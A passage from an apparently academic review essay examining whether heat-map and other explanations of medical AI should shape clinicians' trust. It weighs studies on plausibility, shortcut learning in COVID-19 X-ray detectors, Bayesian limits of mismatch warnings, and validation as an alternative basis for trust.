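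That conclusion goes further than the researchers' measurements. They asked for trust ratings only once, after all the cases, and the average was a fairly high 5.18 out of 7. Nobody used a version of AICare with more sensible weights, so there is no comparison for this figure. The evidence that trust dropped comes from interviews with the clinicians. Both findings can be true, since a doctor can be appalled by one item and still think well of the system overall. But the damage would then be more limited than the researchers suggest when they call such contradictions "fatal to trust".

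One of the nephrologists reacted to a mismatch in the opposite way. She usually watched albumin and potassium, but AICare emphasised sodium and parathyroid hormone. She said this "opened up my thinking" and would prompt her to check the literature. These weights were as unexpected as those on cystatin C, but she could imagine a medical reason for them.

Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*. Five of the nine psychologists who screen patients for a Danish online clinic thought aloud while using a model that suggests which of four conditions to treat. The model lists the questionnaire answers and personal details that count for and against each suggestion. The psychologists trusted it more when these lists resembled their own reasoning. In one invented case, the total scores they normally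 relied on were all low, yet the model suggested a specific phobia, and the explanation showed that this was mainly because the patient had reported one. Several of the psychologists had missed that answer and accepted the suggestion once they saw it. The psychologists were more reserved when a personal detail affected the prediction for no obvious reason. One complained that the explanation "doesn't tell the story why the item is important".

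Once the psychologists trusted the model, a disagreement made them stop and compare its reasoning with their own, but they didn't abandon the model. The group was small and already fairly positive about AI, and a more sceptical one might have been less forgiving.

These cases suggest that clinicians need a reason they can defend after looking into it, even if it isn't the one they expected. Heat maps do badly by this standard. The nephrologist could look up sodium, and the psychologists could find the patient's answer in the record, but a red patch on an X-ray comes with no name or value to look up. A doctor may accept a map that highlights fluid at the base of the lung, remembering that fluid can accompany pneumonia, but no medical knowledge will help explain one that highlights the metal letter. Mismatches may therefore damage trust more in imaging than in the studies of CONCERN and AICare,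 though neither study tested this.

### What clinicians say about highlighted images

Clinicians who assess heat maps in studies check whether the maps match their own reasoning. In *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022), six neurosurgeons rated heat maps on brain tumour scans by how closely the highlighted areas fitted their clinical judgement. They expected the maps to highlight the features inside the tumour that determine its grade.

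Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025) report the most negative reactions in *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*. They trained a network to recognise distal myopathy, a group of muscle diseases, on MRI scans, and asked seven radiologists to comment on five of its heat maps. The radiologists complained of colour outside the relevant anatomy and of maps that were "very broad and generic", which is how a mixed region looks to someone searching for a specific sign. One called a map unreliable and said, "I disagree with what the AI is highlighting". The radiologists had also marked the scans themselves, and on average only 3% to 41% of a map's colour fell inside a given radiologist's markings. Five of the seven said they fully distrusted the model, and the other two leaned towards distrust.

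The radiologists distrusted the network even though it classified the scans well, which seems to fit the whole chain. But they didn't rate their trust before seeing the maps, and no second group saw the diagnoses without them, so we can't tell how much of the distrust the maps caused. The maps also did poorly on a test of faithfulness. On average, blurring the areas with the strongest colour changed the network's output hardly more than blurring the areas with the weakest. The radiologists were probably right to dismiss these maps, but the maps gave them little reason to dismiss the network as well.

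Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, surveyed 47 neurosurgeons about a tool that outlines anatomy on video during surgery on the pituitary gland, which lies close to the carotid arteries. The surgeons saw one still image with five kinds of added explanation and rated each kind. The saliency map had the lowest average score, 3.62 out of 5, and did worst on usefulness. When the surgeons ranked the options, they did not place it significantly above having no explanation. One objected that it concentrated on the obvious boundaries and less on "neighbouring or transitional areas", which are the most dangerous places to operate.

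This resembles the X-ray map that colours the fluid and leaves the opacity bare. However, the researchers mocked up the survey's saliency map in illustration software, and they did not measure trust. The complaint shows what surgeons want from a map, but not how they react when a real network's map lacks it. An accurate map might well have the same gap, because saliency maps are not designed to show where the danger is, which is what the surgeon wanted to know. If a network relies mostly on clear boundaries, a faithful map will colour those and leave the ambiguous tissue between them blank.

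### When two explanations disagree

Interviews in Australian intensive care are harder to reconcile with this view. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), Rahman studied how seven doctors and seven nurses responded when two methods explained the same prediction differently. The clinicians saw two patients whom a system had correctly flagged as likely to deteriorate. Each method listed three main factors behind the alert. For the first patient, one method put the vital sign that had triggered the alarm at the top of its list, and the other left it out. For the second, both methods included the vital sign but ranked it differently.

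The clinicians were not very concerned about discrepancies such as the list without the vital sign, as long as the alerts were accurate, which suggests that mismatches do not automatically erode trust. A senior doctor said that different evidence often leads to the same conclusion. A senior nurse would take an alert seriously even with a poor explanation, because the staff had to find out what was wrong with the patient anyway. Six of the 14 clinicians said in some form that accurate predictions mattered more for their trust than accurate explanations.

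Still, 12 of them associated trust with a system that fits their own thinking, and one doctor preferred one of the explanations because "it fits with my ground truth". Rahman concludes that clinicians tolerate some discrepancy if the alert is accurate and the explanations still make clinical sense, but that they would lose trust in the system if it repeatedly performed poorly.

The set-up of the exercise may explain much of the clinicians' tolerance. Every alert was correct, so the interviews can't show how clinicians treat a strange explanation when the alert may be wrong. Acting on an alert also carries little risk, since it usually means going to look at the patient. Acting on a suggested diagnosis may mean starting a treatment or deciding against one, so a doctor has more reason to want a good explanation first.

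Interviews are good at showing why a clinician dislikes an explanation. But the view also predicts that the clinician will give less weight to the system's next piece of advice, and establishing that takes an experiment. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), Strong, Rogers and colleagues reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI. Of the 57 that measured trust, 41 relied mainly on self-reports.

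### The objection to plausibility as a goal

If explanations that match clinical reasoning earn trust, developers have a reason to optimise for the match. Jin, Li and Hamarneh object to this in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023; XAI means explainable AI). As Abbaspour Onari and colleagues summarise the argument, developers can check a diagnosis against the patient's condition and expert judgement, but they have to check an explanation against the network's own decision process. People and networks also learn from different experience, so they can both be right for different reasons.

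*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) criticises scoring explanations by their fit with human knowledge, because that knowledge is independent of the model. Developers who wanted maps that match radiologists' outlines could write a second program that finds opacities and colours them red without using the network. Its maps would get the same high score for any network, including one that relies on the metal letter.

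Real developers are unlikely to do anything so crude, but choosing a mapping method by how its maps look can have a similar effect. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) regards this as an ethical issue. People who ask for an explanation want to understand how the system reached its decision, and persuading them that the decision is right does not help them understand it, even if it is right. The harm could also outlast a single decision. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) raises the concern that poorly designed explanations could spread false knowledge among their users.

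Clinicians sometimes want explanations that a system cannot accurately give. Many of those interviewed about CONCERN wanted to know which single value had turned a patient's circle yellow or red, but Schwartz and colleagues note that many such systems have no single cause to report. One of the Danish psychologists saw a related danger in agreement, saying that the model had gained trust by reaching the same conclusions but adding, "who knows if I'm wrong and this is wrong as well".

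Defenders of the view can reply that clinicians can't use an explanation that makes no sense to them, however faithfully it describes the model. A complete account of how DenseNet-121 reached a diagnosis would include the weights of 1,024 feature maps, and no doctor could use it. In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025), users found technical explanations unintelligible even when they were correct, and asked for explanations linked to patient care. The paper recommends giving up some technical exactness for explanations that make sense in context. It also quotes an expert's warning that a false explanation could do particular harm in medicine.

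The reply correctly shows that clinicians must be able to understand an explanation, but not that they must agree with it. A doctor who knows that models can learn shortcuts can understand a map that highlights the metal letter, and has good reason to trust the system less because of it.

How developers achieve a match also matters. They can adjust the mapping method until the colour falls on the opacity, but this doesn't change the network. They can also change the network, for instance by covering the letters in the training images so that it has to learn from the lungs, and then test whether the maps are faithful. A match then reflects a real improvement, and the extra trust is at least partly deserved. Some researchers go further and build networks that base their predictions on named clinical concepts. Even then, requiring a match may exclude a valid sign that a network has learned but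 doctors don't yet look for. If AICare's developers had allowed only the factors that clinicians expected, the nephrologist would have had no reason to look up sodium.

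## The view that a wrong-looking explanation is a useful warning

Developers who adjust a heat map until it looks right may be hiding a fault that doctors would be better off seeing. People who hold this view, such as Cinà and colleagues, see some loss of trust as part of an explanation's purpose.

A misplaced heat map could be a sign that the model relies on a shortcut or that its diagnosis is wrong. Researchers have good examples of heat maps helping to expose shortcuts, but the evidence that misplaced maps identify wrong diagnoses is much weaker.

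### Shortcuts in COVID-19 detectors

In 2020, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to find out what such networks learn. The 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients came from a public collection assembled from journal figures and websites, while the 112,120 X-rays of other patients came from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the style of the lettering, could therefore serve as a shortcut for telling COVID-19 patients from the rest.

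The networks did very well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half of their performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then made saliency maps. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted the side-marker letters, arrows that someone had added to the published images, or the image edges. On one X-ray of a COVID-19 patient, the map highlighted only the diaphragm.

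The researchers tested the maps by swapping the letters between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without, and compared the effect with that of swapping random patches of the same size. After the letters were swapped, the network's odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative X-ray and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches had much less effect. The maps had also highlighted shoulders, which tended to sit higher in the COVID-19 images. When the researchers moved the shoulders and collarbones of a negative X-ray into the top corners, the odds rose about 700-fold.

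This is about the best example for the warning view, but the heat maps were only part of the evidence. The poor results in Valencia had already shown that something was wrong, the maps suggested where to look, and the swaps confirmed it. Developers can make such checks, unlike a doctor with one patient's map. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) describes a procedure in which developers use explanations to find a shortcut, correct the network and evaluate it again, and applies it to four tasks, including melanoma detection and the diagnosis of enlarged hearts. However, *RoentMod* (2025) notes that identifying shortcuts takes effort because experts have to go through large sets of saliency maps by hand.

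On X-rays from the original sources, the letters mostly led the networks to the right answer, so a highlighted letter was also not a sign that the diagnosis was wrong. A doctor there who rejected the advice whenever a letter lit up would have rejected many correct diagnoses, even though doubting the system was justified.

Heat maps can sometimes show why a diagnosis is wrong. *Deep learning-based identification of aberrant anterior tibial artery on knee MRI* describes a network that looks for an artery with an unusual course near the knee. The network flagged one patient who didn't have the anomaly, with a probability of 68%, and the heat map's colour probably lay on a normal blood vessel. A radiologist who recognised the vessel could have dismissed the suggestion. But the colour was on the right sort of structure, so only someone who knew the anatomy well would notice the error. A single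 example also doesn't show how often this happens.

### Looking again at disputed recordings

A study of sleep technicians gives some idea of how clinicians might use such warnings. These technicians sort each 30-second stretch of a brain-wave recording into one of five stages, from waking to deep sleep and dreaming. In *A Clinical Decision Support System for Sleep Staging Tasks*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2022) built a system that suggests a stage and marks the wave patterns behind the suggestion. It also highlights the parts of the signal that most influenced its neural network, much as a heat map does on an image. The researchers interviewed nine technicians after they had scored recordings with the system.

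One technician said that, without the explanations, they might have concluded from disagreements that the AI wasn't accurate enough. With the explanations, the technician rechecked the recordings to see whether there were strong enough grounds to overrule the AI. Another noticed that the system mistook sweat artefacts (disturbances in the signal) for the slow delta waves of deep sleep, and from then on checked the marked waves whenever the system suggested deep sleep.

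The second technician learned what a particular mismatch meant and used it to decide where to look, which is what defenders of the warning view hope for. The first technician's case is less clear, because the explanations made the system seem more reasonable, which is the opposite of a warning. Looking again may still have been the right response, since either the technician or the AI could have been wrong.

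These habits did not show up in the overall results. Hwang and colleagues included wrong suggestions, expecting faulty explanations to help technicians spot them. The AI had misjudged 121 of the 392 stretches of recording. The technicians detected these errors no better with explanations than with the AI's suggestions alone, and in both conditions they changed only about 16% of the errors they detected to the correct stage. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the explanations made the AI's suggestions convincing but failed to reveal the doubtful ones. With only nine technicians, the study cannot rule out a small benefit, but its measurements showed no evidence of one.

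### How far a mismatch should lower confidence

Part of the difficulty is that a mismatch means little until one knows how often it accompanies right advice and how often it accompanies wrong advice. Bayes' rule combines these two rates with the system's accuracy. If $R$ stands for right advice, $W$ for wrong advice and $M$ for a mismatched map, the chance that advice with a mismatched map is right is:

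$$P(R \mid M) = \frac{P(M \mid R)\,P(R)}{P(M \mid R)\,P(R) + P(M \mid W)\,P(W)}$$

Suppose a system is right about 70 of 100 patients, and a mismatch appears in 20% of the cases it gets right and 60% of the cases it gets wrong. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from any study.

| | Mismatched map | Matching map | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | 14 | 56 | 70 |
| Advice is wrong | 18 | 12 | 30 |
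| Chance that the advice is right | 44% | 82% | 70% |

A mismatch lowers the chance that the advice is right from 70% to 44% (14 of 32), and a match raises it to 82% (56 of 68). If mismatches were equally common among right and wrong suggestions, say at 40%, they would accompany 28 right suggestions and 12 wrong ones. The chance would stay at 70%, and the doctor should ignore the mismatches. The size of the drop depends on the ratio between the two mismatch rates. Rates of 2% for right suggestions and 6% for wrong ones would also lower the chance to 44%, but the warning would appear far less often.

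Rejecting the advice at every mismatch would not help much, even with these favourable numbers. Suppose the advice is a yes or no about pneumonia, and the doctor follows it when the map matches and does the opposite when it doesn't. The doctor is right about 74 patients, compared with 70 for someone who always follows the advice. Using the mismatch as a prompt to look again would make more sense. Re-examining 32 patients gives the doctor a chance to catch 18 of the 30 errors. The other 12 errors come with good-looking maps, which will probably make the doctor more confident in them.

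The warning should also carry less weight as the system improves. If the mismatch rates stay the same but the system is right 90% of the time, advice with a mismatched map is still right 75% of the time. A mismatch makes the advice more likely wrong than right only if the ratio of the mismatch rates (3 here) is greater than the system's overall odds of being right. Those odds are about 2.3 to 1 for the first system and 9 to 1 for the second.

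Doctors rarely know either rate, and published evaluations often give only one. For example, the finding that 9% of *PulmoX-Net* maps had colour on artefacts covers only correctly classified images. The warning would be as strong as in the table if the rate for wrongly classified images were 27%, but worthless if it were also 9%.

For the same reason, DeGrave and colleagues could learn more from many maps than a doctor can from one. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a network relies on the metal letter, and that maps highlight the letter 80% of the time if the network relies on it and 20% of the time if it doesn't. One map highlighting the letter raises the chance to about 17%, and three in a row raise it to about 77%. This assumes that stray highlights occur independently across patients. If the mapping method tends to highlight bright letters whatever the network uses, more maps will repeat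 the same false alarm.

### Testing whether plausibility is informative

Jin and colleagues call a difference between the two rates "informative plausibility". They made it one of their guidelines for clinical AI, with faithfulness as a precondition.

One of the networks in their tests classified brain tumours as lower or higher grade from four types of MRI scan, and another detected torn cartilage on knee MRI. The researchers scored plausibility by measuring how much of a map's colour fell inside the region that a person had marked, giving more weight to the scans that mattered more to the network's prediction. On the tumour task, this score correlated moderately with doctors' ratings of the maps (0.59). The doctors agreed poorly about which maps were good, so a map that makes one doctor doubt the network may reassure another.

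On the knee task, the plausibility score didn't help distinguish right predictions from wrong ones. The researchers tested 12 methods, and the median scores for right and wrong predictions never differed by more than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Where they differed, the wrong predictions had slightly more plausible maps.

The tumour results looked more encouraging at first. Six of 16 methods gave significantly more plausible maps for right predictions than for wrong ones. The best was occlusion, which covers parts of the image in turn and records how the output changes, with a median score of 0.55 for right predictions and 0.24 for wrong ones. Grad-CAM scored 0.04 for both. But even occlusion's scores overlapped so much that a given score could easily belong to a right or a wrong prediction. Part of the gap also arose because maps for higher-grade tumours generally scored better. When the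 researchers analysed each predicted grade separately, two methods still showed a difference for higher-grade predictions and none did for lower-grade ones.

On the tumour task, all 16 methods produced more plausible maps when the network gave a higher probability for its prediction. Jin and colleagues point out that clinicians can read that probability directly, without interpreting a map. This fits Chapagai and colleagues' result that a network's confidence separated right from wrong findings better than the position of the colour did.

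A doctor could also learn the wrong lesson from experience, because stray colour was a mild warning sign in Hanoi but, if anything, the opposite at the training hospital. Chapagai and colleagues think much of this reversal came from the mix of diseases. When they looked at one type of finding at a time, the position of the colour was close to useless at both places. Suppose a system often flags enlarged hearts, and its maps for them centre on the chest. Chest-centred maps will seem to be a good sign at a hospital where the system is usually right about enlarged hearts, and a bad sign at one where it is usually wrong. The map doesn't help a doctor judge whether a particular heart is enlarged at either hospital. The researchers also recalibrated the combined warning system with correct diagnoses from each hospital, but adding the maps still didn't help it detect false positives.

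When DenseNet-121 did not flag a disease, its maps were more concentrated on the chest if the patient had the disease than if they didn't, which is the reverse of the usual interpretation. The network may have detected real evidence of the disease, but not quite enough to cross its threshold. A well-placed map beside the advice "no pneumonia" could therefore be a reason to look again, although the network's confidence was a better guide here too.

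### False alarms and weaker signals

Imprecise mapping, whether it comes from a coarse grid or from a method that misrepresents what the network used, brings the mismatch rates for right and wrong advice closer together. Suppose half of the maps in the illustrative example are so poor that they look mismatched 50% of the time, whether or not the advice is right. Mismatches then accompany 35% of right advice and 55% of wrong advice. A mismatch lowers the chance that the advice is right only to 60%, instead of 44%, and a match raises it to 77%. The doctor can therefore learn much less from the map, although the network is as accurate as before.

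Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measured false alarms by deliberately building shortcuts into networks. In one task, estimating the age of a child's bones from a hand X-ray, they pasted a hospital tag onto the training images of children who had not reached puberty. They counted a network as relying on the tag only if adding it to other images switched the network's answer to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time. For comparison, they used a normal network whose answer switched less than 10% of the time when the tag was added.

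They then compared four methods' maps with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, using a similarity score where 1 means identical. When the network relied on the tag, the average scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.81. When it didn't, they still ranged from 0.46 to 0.61, and the upper end of that range counts as moderate similarity. On knee X-rays the gap was smaller, and for one method it almost disappeared (0.49 against 0.48). The study didn't test Grad-CAM, but for these methods a highlighted tag was rather weak evidence that the network was using it. Collecting more maps can't fix this sort of repeated false alarm, which is why the swapped letters in the COVID-19 study matter so much.

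Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a network that classifies dog breeds. Some of the networks relied on a planted shortcut. People who didn't know what shortcut to look for never clearly rejected the faulty networks, whichever explanation they saw. Even when people were told about possible shortcuts, those shown heat maps didn't reject the faulty networks. The only group that did saw a different kind of explanation, which tests whether a named concept affects the output. The participants weren't clinicians, who might be quicker to object when a heat map highlights a hospital tag on an X-ray. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more hopefully that some explanations may be able to detect shortcuts that nobody has specified in advance.

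### The right place but the wrong feature

A doctor who treats mismatches as warnings will also treat matches as reassurance, but some shortcuts produce maps that look right. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists chest drains, which misled the network in Wienholt and colleagues' study, among the known shortcuts in X-rays. A drain sits near the disease it treats, so a coarse map could look much the same whether the network relies on the drain or recognises the collapsed lung.

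Other shortcuts have no location. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) shows that the contrast and sharpness of an X-ray, which depend on the equipment and its settings, can act as shortcuts for detecting COVID-19. These properties belong to the whole image, so the heat map for a network that uses them may well highlight the lungs. One of the shortcuts that Adebayo and colleagues planted was a blurred background, and none of the heat-map methods reliably revealed it. Networks can also work out a patient's race from medical images in which experts see no sign of it, so a doctor can't recognise a feature like that in the highlighted area.

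Clinicians could therefore see matching maps from a system for months and still have little reason to think it would work at another hospital. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested something close to this by training networks with masks that experts had drawn around the relevant features. The training improved performance on images that differed from the training data, but the improvement did not closely follow how far the maps had moved onto the marked features. Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always have a position in the image, in which case a heat map could not show it.

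## The view that validation, not explanation, should ground trust

A doctor could study every heat map and still miss a shortcut the model has learned if it isn't confined to one part of the image. Ghassemi and colleagues would instead base trust on validation, testing the model both on data like its training data and on patients from other hospitals. They caution against requiring explanations for clinical use, and they object to using heat maps to support decisions about individual patients, but not to developers using them to look for faults.

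### Guessing what the network used

Ghassemi and colleagues mainly argue that even the hottest part of a heat map usually contains both useful and useless information, so the doctor has to guess what the network used. A red blob over the lower left lung could reflect the opacity, the edge of the heart, the wire, or a fine texture left by the X-ray machine that no human would notice. They expect that doctors will tend to assume the network used the same information they would have used themselves, and so overlook its mistakes.

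The claim about the map is hard to dispute, and Cinà and colleagues, who defend explanations, make much the same point with their kidney-shaped area. But a mixed region still provides some information. Suppose that before seeing the map, a doctor thinks there is an 80% chance that the network used the opacity, a 10% chance that it used the wire and a 10% chance that it used the metal letter near the shoulder. If the map is accurate, a blob over the lower lung rules out the letter, which raises the chance that the network used the opacity to 89% (80 out of 90) and the chance that it used the wire to 11%. A charitable doctor takes the blob as proof that the network used the opacity, and so becomes 100% sure when the map justifies only 89%. If the map might be inaccurate, it justifies less.

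The claim about doctors is a psychological prediction, and argument alone can't establish it. It needs evidence of how clinicians read real maps.

### A false sense of understanding

In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) call what a doctor gets from such a map "ersatz understanding". They object to keeping a complex model and adding a second algorithm that approximates its behaviour afterwards, but not to models simple enough to read directly, such as a short decision tree. The reasons the second algorithm gives may not be the ones that produced the diagnosis, so doctors believe they understand the model better when they don't. They add that changing a few pixels can produce a very different explanation, and that people tend to turn explanations into stories that fit their prior beliefs. They also warn that medicine has a long record of treatments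 that seemed to make sense but didn't work.

Their description fits LIME, which builds a simple approximation of a network, better than it fits Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM's map for DenseNet-121 is an exact account of the final grid, so it would be wrong to call it a rationalisation with no connection to the real reasons. Doctors can still misunderstand the map when an opacity and a wire share a cell.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a position paper whose many co-authors include Ghassemi, takes the criticism further. It calls for the field to stop trying to win users' trust with after-the-fact explanations. It argues, in part, that if an explanation were completely faithful to a model, the model would no longer be a black box and wouldn't need explaining, and that any other explanation is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness.

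This does not seem to follow, because an explanation can be accurate about part of what a network does without reproducing all of it, as the map for DenseNet-121 is. Afroogh and colleagues' own glossary distinguishes faithfulness from completeness, which is whether an explanation gives enough detail to show what the model is doing. Heat maps can more clearly be criticized as incomplete than as unfaithful.

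They propose that, instead of relying on explanations, qualified experts test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and certify its performance without making claims about how it works. They define trust as psychological confidence, which can come from familiarity alone, and reliance as dependence based on consistent, checkable performance. By these definitions, a doctor could reasonably rely on a well-tested system without feeling that they understood it.

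### Trusting AI the way doctors trust drugs

Doctors already rely on validation with medicines. Babic and colleagues note that many physicians know little about the trials behind a drug they prescribe, but trust it because a regulator approved it and other experts have examined it. The equivalent for AI, at least for higher-risk systems, would be well-designed clinical trials that measure how a system performs when its intended users work with it. Babic and colleagues make an exception for decisions about fairness, such as which patients get a limited number of dialysis machines. There they would use a model designed to be interpretable, even if it were somewhat less accurate.

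The proposal depends on trials that often haven't been done. When Babic and colleagues were writing, most AI devices on the American market had reached it through a pathway that requires the maker to show only that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, usually without a clinical trial. A doctor who wanted to base trust on validation would often have had little evidence to use.

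*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications on whether clinical AI must be explainable and found no consensus and no trend over time. Several of the arguments in the review compare clinical AI with drugs. One objection to the comparison is that a drug that works in a trial will usually work elsewhere, whereas a network may fail at another hospital in the same city. A network that detects diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but in a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting made many images impossible to grade.

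Blackman and Veerapen reply that a clinician can compare a patient with the people in the training data, as they would with participants in a drug trial. They also think such problems come from the quality of the algorithm and its data. Open development practices would reveal these problems, but an explanation of a single output would not, because a wrong answer can come with a sensible-looking explanation.

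Validation on X-rays from Valencia exposed the COVID-19 detectors' flaws before any saliency map did, but it protected only people who knew about it. A doctor whose hospital has different scanners or patients from the validation site also has to judge whether the results carry over. Comparing patients' ages and ethnicities won't reveal differences in the images' lighting or lettering. Local testing would help if the hospital has enough confirmed diagnoses to test against.

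Another objection in the review is that an accurate network doesn't necessarily improve patients' health, because doctors respond to an algorithm differently than to their own judgement or a colleague's advice. This is a problem for anyone who would validate the network alone, but much less of one for Babic and colleagues, since a trial with real users would include those responses.

### Thirty-five neurosurgeons

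If heat maps gave doctors useful information about a diagnosis, adding one to a prediction should improve their decisions. Ud Din and colleagues highlight two studies, both of which they rate at low risk of bias, as evidence that it often doesn't. Only the study with neurosurgeons tests the effect of adding a heat map to a prediction.

Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation* (2024), recruited 35 neurosurgeons in Canada, most of them still in training. Each was asked to decide from each of 25 MRI scans whether the tumour was a glioblastoma (the highest grade) or a lower-grade glioma. They answered three times for every scan, first on their own, then after seeing the AI's answer, and finally after seeing a heat map. The AI was right about 22 of the 25 tumours. The maps came from SmoothGrad, the most faithful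 of 16 methods in the group's earlier tests, although none of the 16 had met the group's standard.

The surgeons' average accuracy was 82.5% on their own, 87.7% with the AI's answer and 88.5% with the heat map as well. The improvement from the AI's answer was statistically significant, but the further improvement from the map was not. The researchers also published counts of individual decisions, so readers can separate the cases the AI got right from those it got wrong.

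| Surgeons' correct decisions | AI right (670 decisions) | AI wrong (89 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| On their own | 576 | 50 |
| After the AI's answer | 612 | 42 |
| After the heat map | 616 | 43 |

When the AI was wrong, its answer led surgeons to abandon eight correct decisions. Surgeons changed 13 of their 759 decisions after seeing a heat map, nine to the right grade and four to the wrong one. In the cases where the AI was wrong, they dropped its answer three times and adopted it twice, so the maps recovered a net one correct decision. If the maps did show signs that the advice was wrong, these surgeons hardly ever acted on them.

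The study's design may have made the maps look less useful than they are. The surgeons had already answered twice before they saw a map, and Jin and colleagues point out that people are often reluctant to revise an answer they have committed to. Also, the AI was wrong about only three tumours, so the right-hand column depends heavily on those scans.

Interviews and written comments give some idea of how the surgeons interpreted the maps. One surgeon saw colour on part of a tumour and wondered whether it marked dead tissue at the core, but the map had left more dead tissue elsewhere uncoloured. The surgeon gave up, saying "it's just confusing". This is the problem of the mixed region, but the surgeon didn't make the charitable guess about the map's meaning that Ghassemi and colleagues expect, because the obvious medical interpretation didn't fit. A less patient surgeon might have accepted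 that interpretation, and one surgeon's comment can't show how common either reaction is.

The study also measured trust, on a scale from 0 to 10. The average was 5.3 before the surgeons knew anything about the AI, 6.7 after they saw its test results, and 6.6 after they had used it, with maps, on all 25 scans. This fits the idea that performance figures can ground trust, and the maps didn't visibly add to it. But the ratings became much more spread out during use, so some surgeons came to trust the AI more and others less, even though the average barely changed. Because the test results were good, the study doesn't show whether poor results would have lowered trust as they should.

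Ud Din and colleagues count this study among 23 that found a positive effect on clinicians' decisions, citing the rise from 82.5% to 88.5%. But surgeons had gained 5.2 of those 6 points before they saw a map. Any study that compares doctors working alone with doctors who get a prediction and an explanation together could likewise mistake the prediction's effect for the explanation's. According to the review, a study of 16 orthopaedists that did separate the two also found no gain in accuracy from adding saliency maps to AI predictions.

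### A survey in two emergency departments

Ud Din and colleagues misreport the other study's findings. They describe it as a real-world test in which 45 emergency physicians saw Grad-CAM heat maps and did not change their diagnoses, which would have been strong evidence.

Carlile, Hurt and colleagues (2020), in *Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia*, introduced an AI tool in two Californian emergency departments in spring 2020 and asked physicians three short questions about it. Forty-five physicians answered for 202 X-rays, and for 41 of these (20%) they said the tool had contributed to a decision. They mentioned the treatment plan in 12 of those 41 answers, further tests in 11 and the final diagnosis in six. The researchers didn't record diagnoses before and after physicians saw the tool's output, so they couldn't establish that diagnoses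 stayed the same, and the six answers suggest that some may have changed.

The study also does not compare a heat map with a prediction shown alone. The colours showed the estimated probability of pneumonia at each point in the X-ray, so they were the tool's advice, not an explanation of a separate diagnosis. Carlile and colleagues could have displayed a number instead, but chose the map so that physicians would weigh it against everything else they knew about the patient.

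The survey suggests that an accurate tool may have little influence in a busy department, since in 80% of answers physicians said it had not contributed to a decision. Even this is uncertain, because physicians could decline to answer, and those who liked or disliked the tool may have been more likely to respond. The study doesn't support the view that validation matters more than explanation.

### Average accuracy and the individual patient

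Critics of the validation view reply that a doctor has to decide about one patient, and a system's average accuracy doesn't settle whether its advice about that patient is right. For example, the AI was right in 88% of the neurosurgeons' decisions, but a surgeon mostly needs to know whether to believe it when the two disagree. When they initially disagreed, the AI was right in 94 of 144 decisions (65%), compared with 94% of the decisions where they agreed. A surgeon who assumed the AI had an 88% chance of being right in a disagreement would have deferred to it far too readily.

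The surgeons seem to have had some sense of when to defer to the AI. They switched to its answer in 44 of the 144 disagreements, and it was right in 36 of those 44 (82%). They did this before seeing any heat map, presumably by considering how sure they were of their own answer. But they deferred too rarely. They were right in 78 of the 144 cases after seeing the AI's answer, and would have been right in 94 if they had deferred every time, even though the AI's average accuracy was a poor guide to any one disagreement.

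Validation that reports accuracy separately for different groups of patients can reduce the problem. Suppose a system is right about 900 of 1,000 patients. It could be right about 846 of the 900 who had a standard X-ray but only 54 of the 100 who had a portable one because they were too ill to leave their beds. A doctor who knows only the overall figure will trust the advice about bedside patients far too much. This approach is limited because the groups get smaller as patients are described more specifically, and no trial can include enough patients just like the one on the screen. Doctors have the same difficulty with blood tests, and deal with it by considering the result alongside everything else they know.

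The critics are right that an average leaves out information about individual patients, but a heat map doesn't necessarily supply it. The map would have to look different when the advice is wrong, and Chapagai and colleagues found that it hardly does. The need for this information is a better argument for displaying the network's confidence, which did somewhat better in their tests.

### The defence of imperfect explanations

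Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, accept that these explanations only approximate what a model does, but argue they can still be useful. Their best evidence is an experiment by Senoner and colleagues (2024), in which radiologists used an AI to help look for lung lesions on chest X-rays. Those who also had saliency maps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than those who had the AI alone. Those with the maps were more likely to follow correct advice and to overrule wrong advice, an effect the neurosurgeons' maps did not have.

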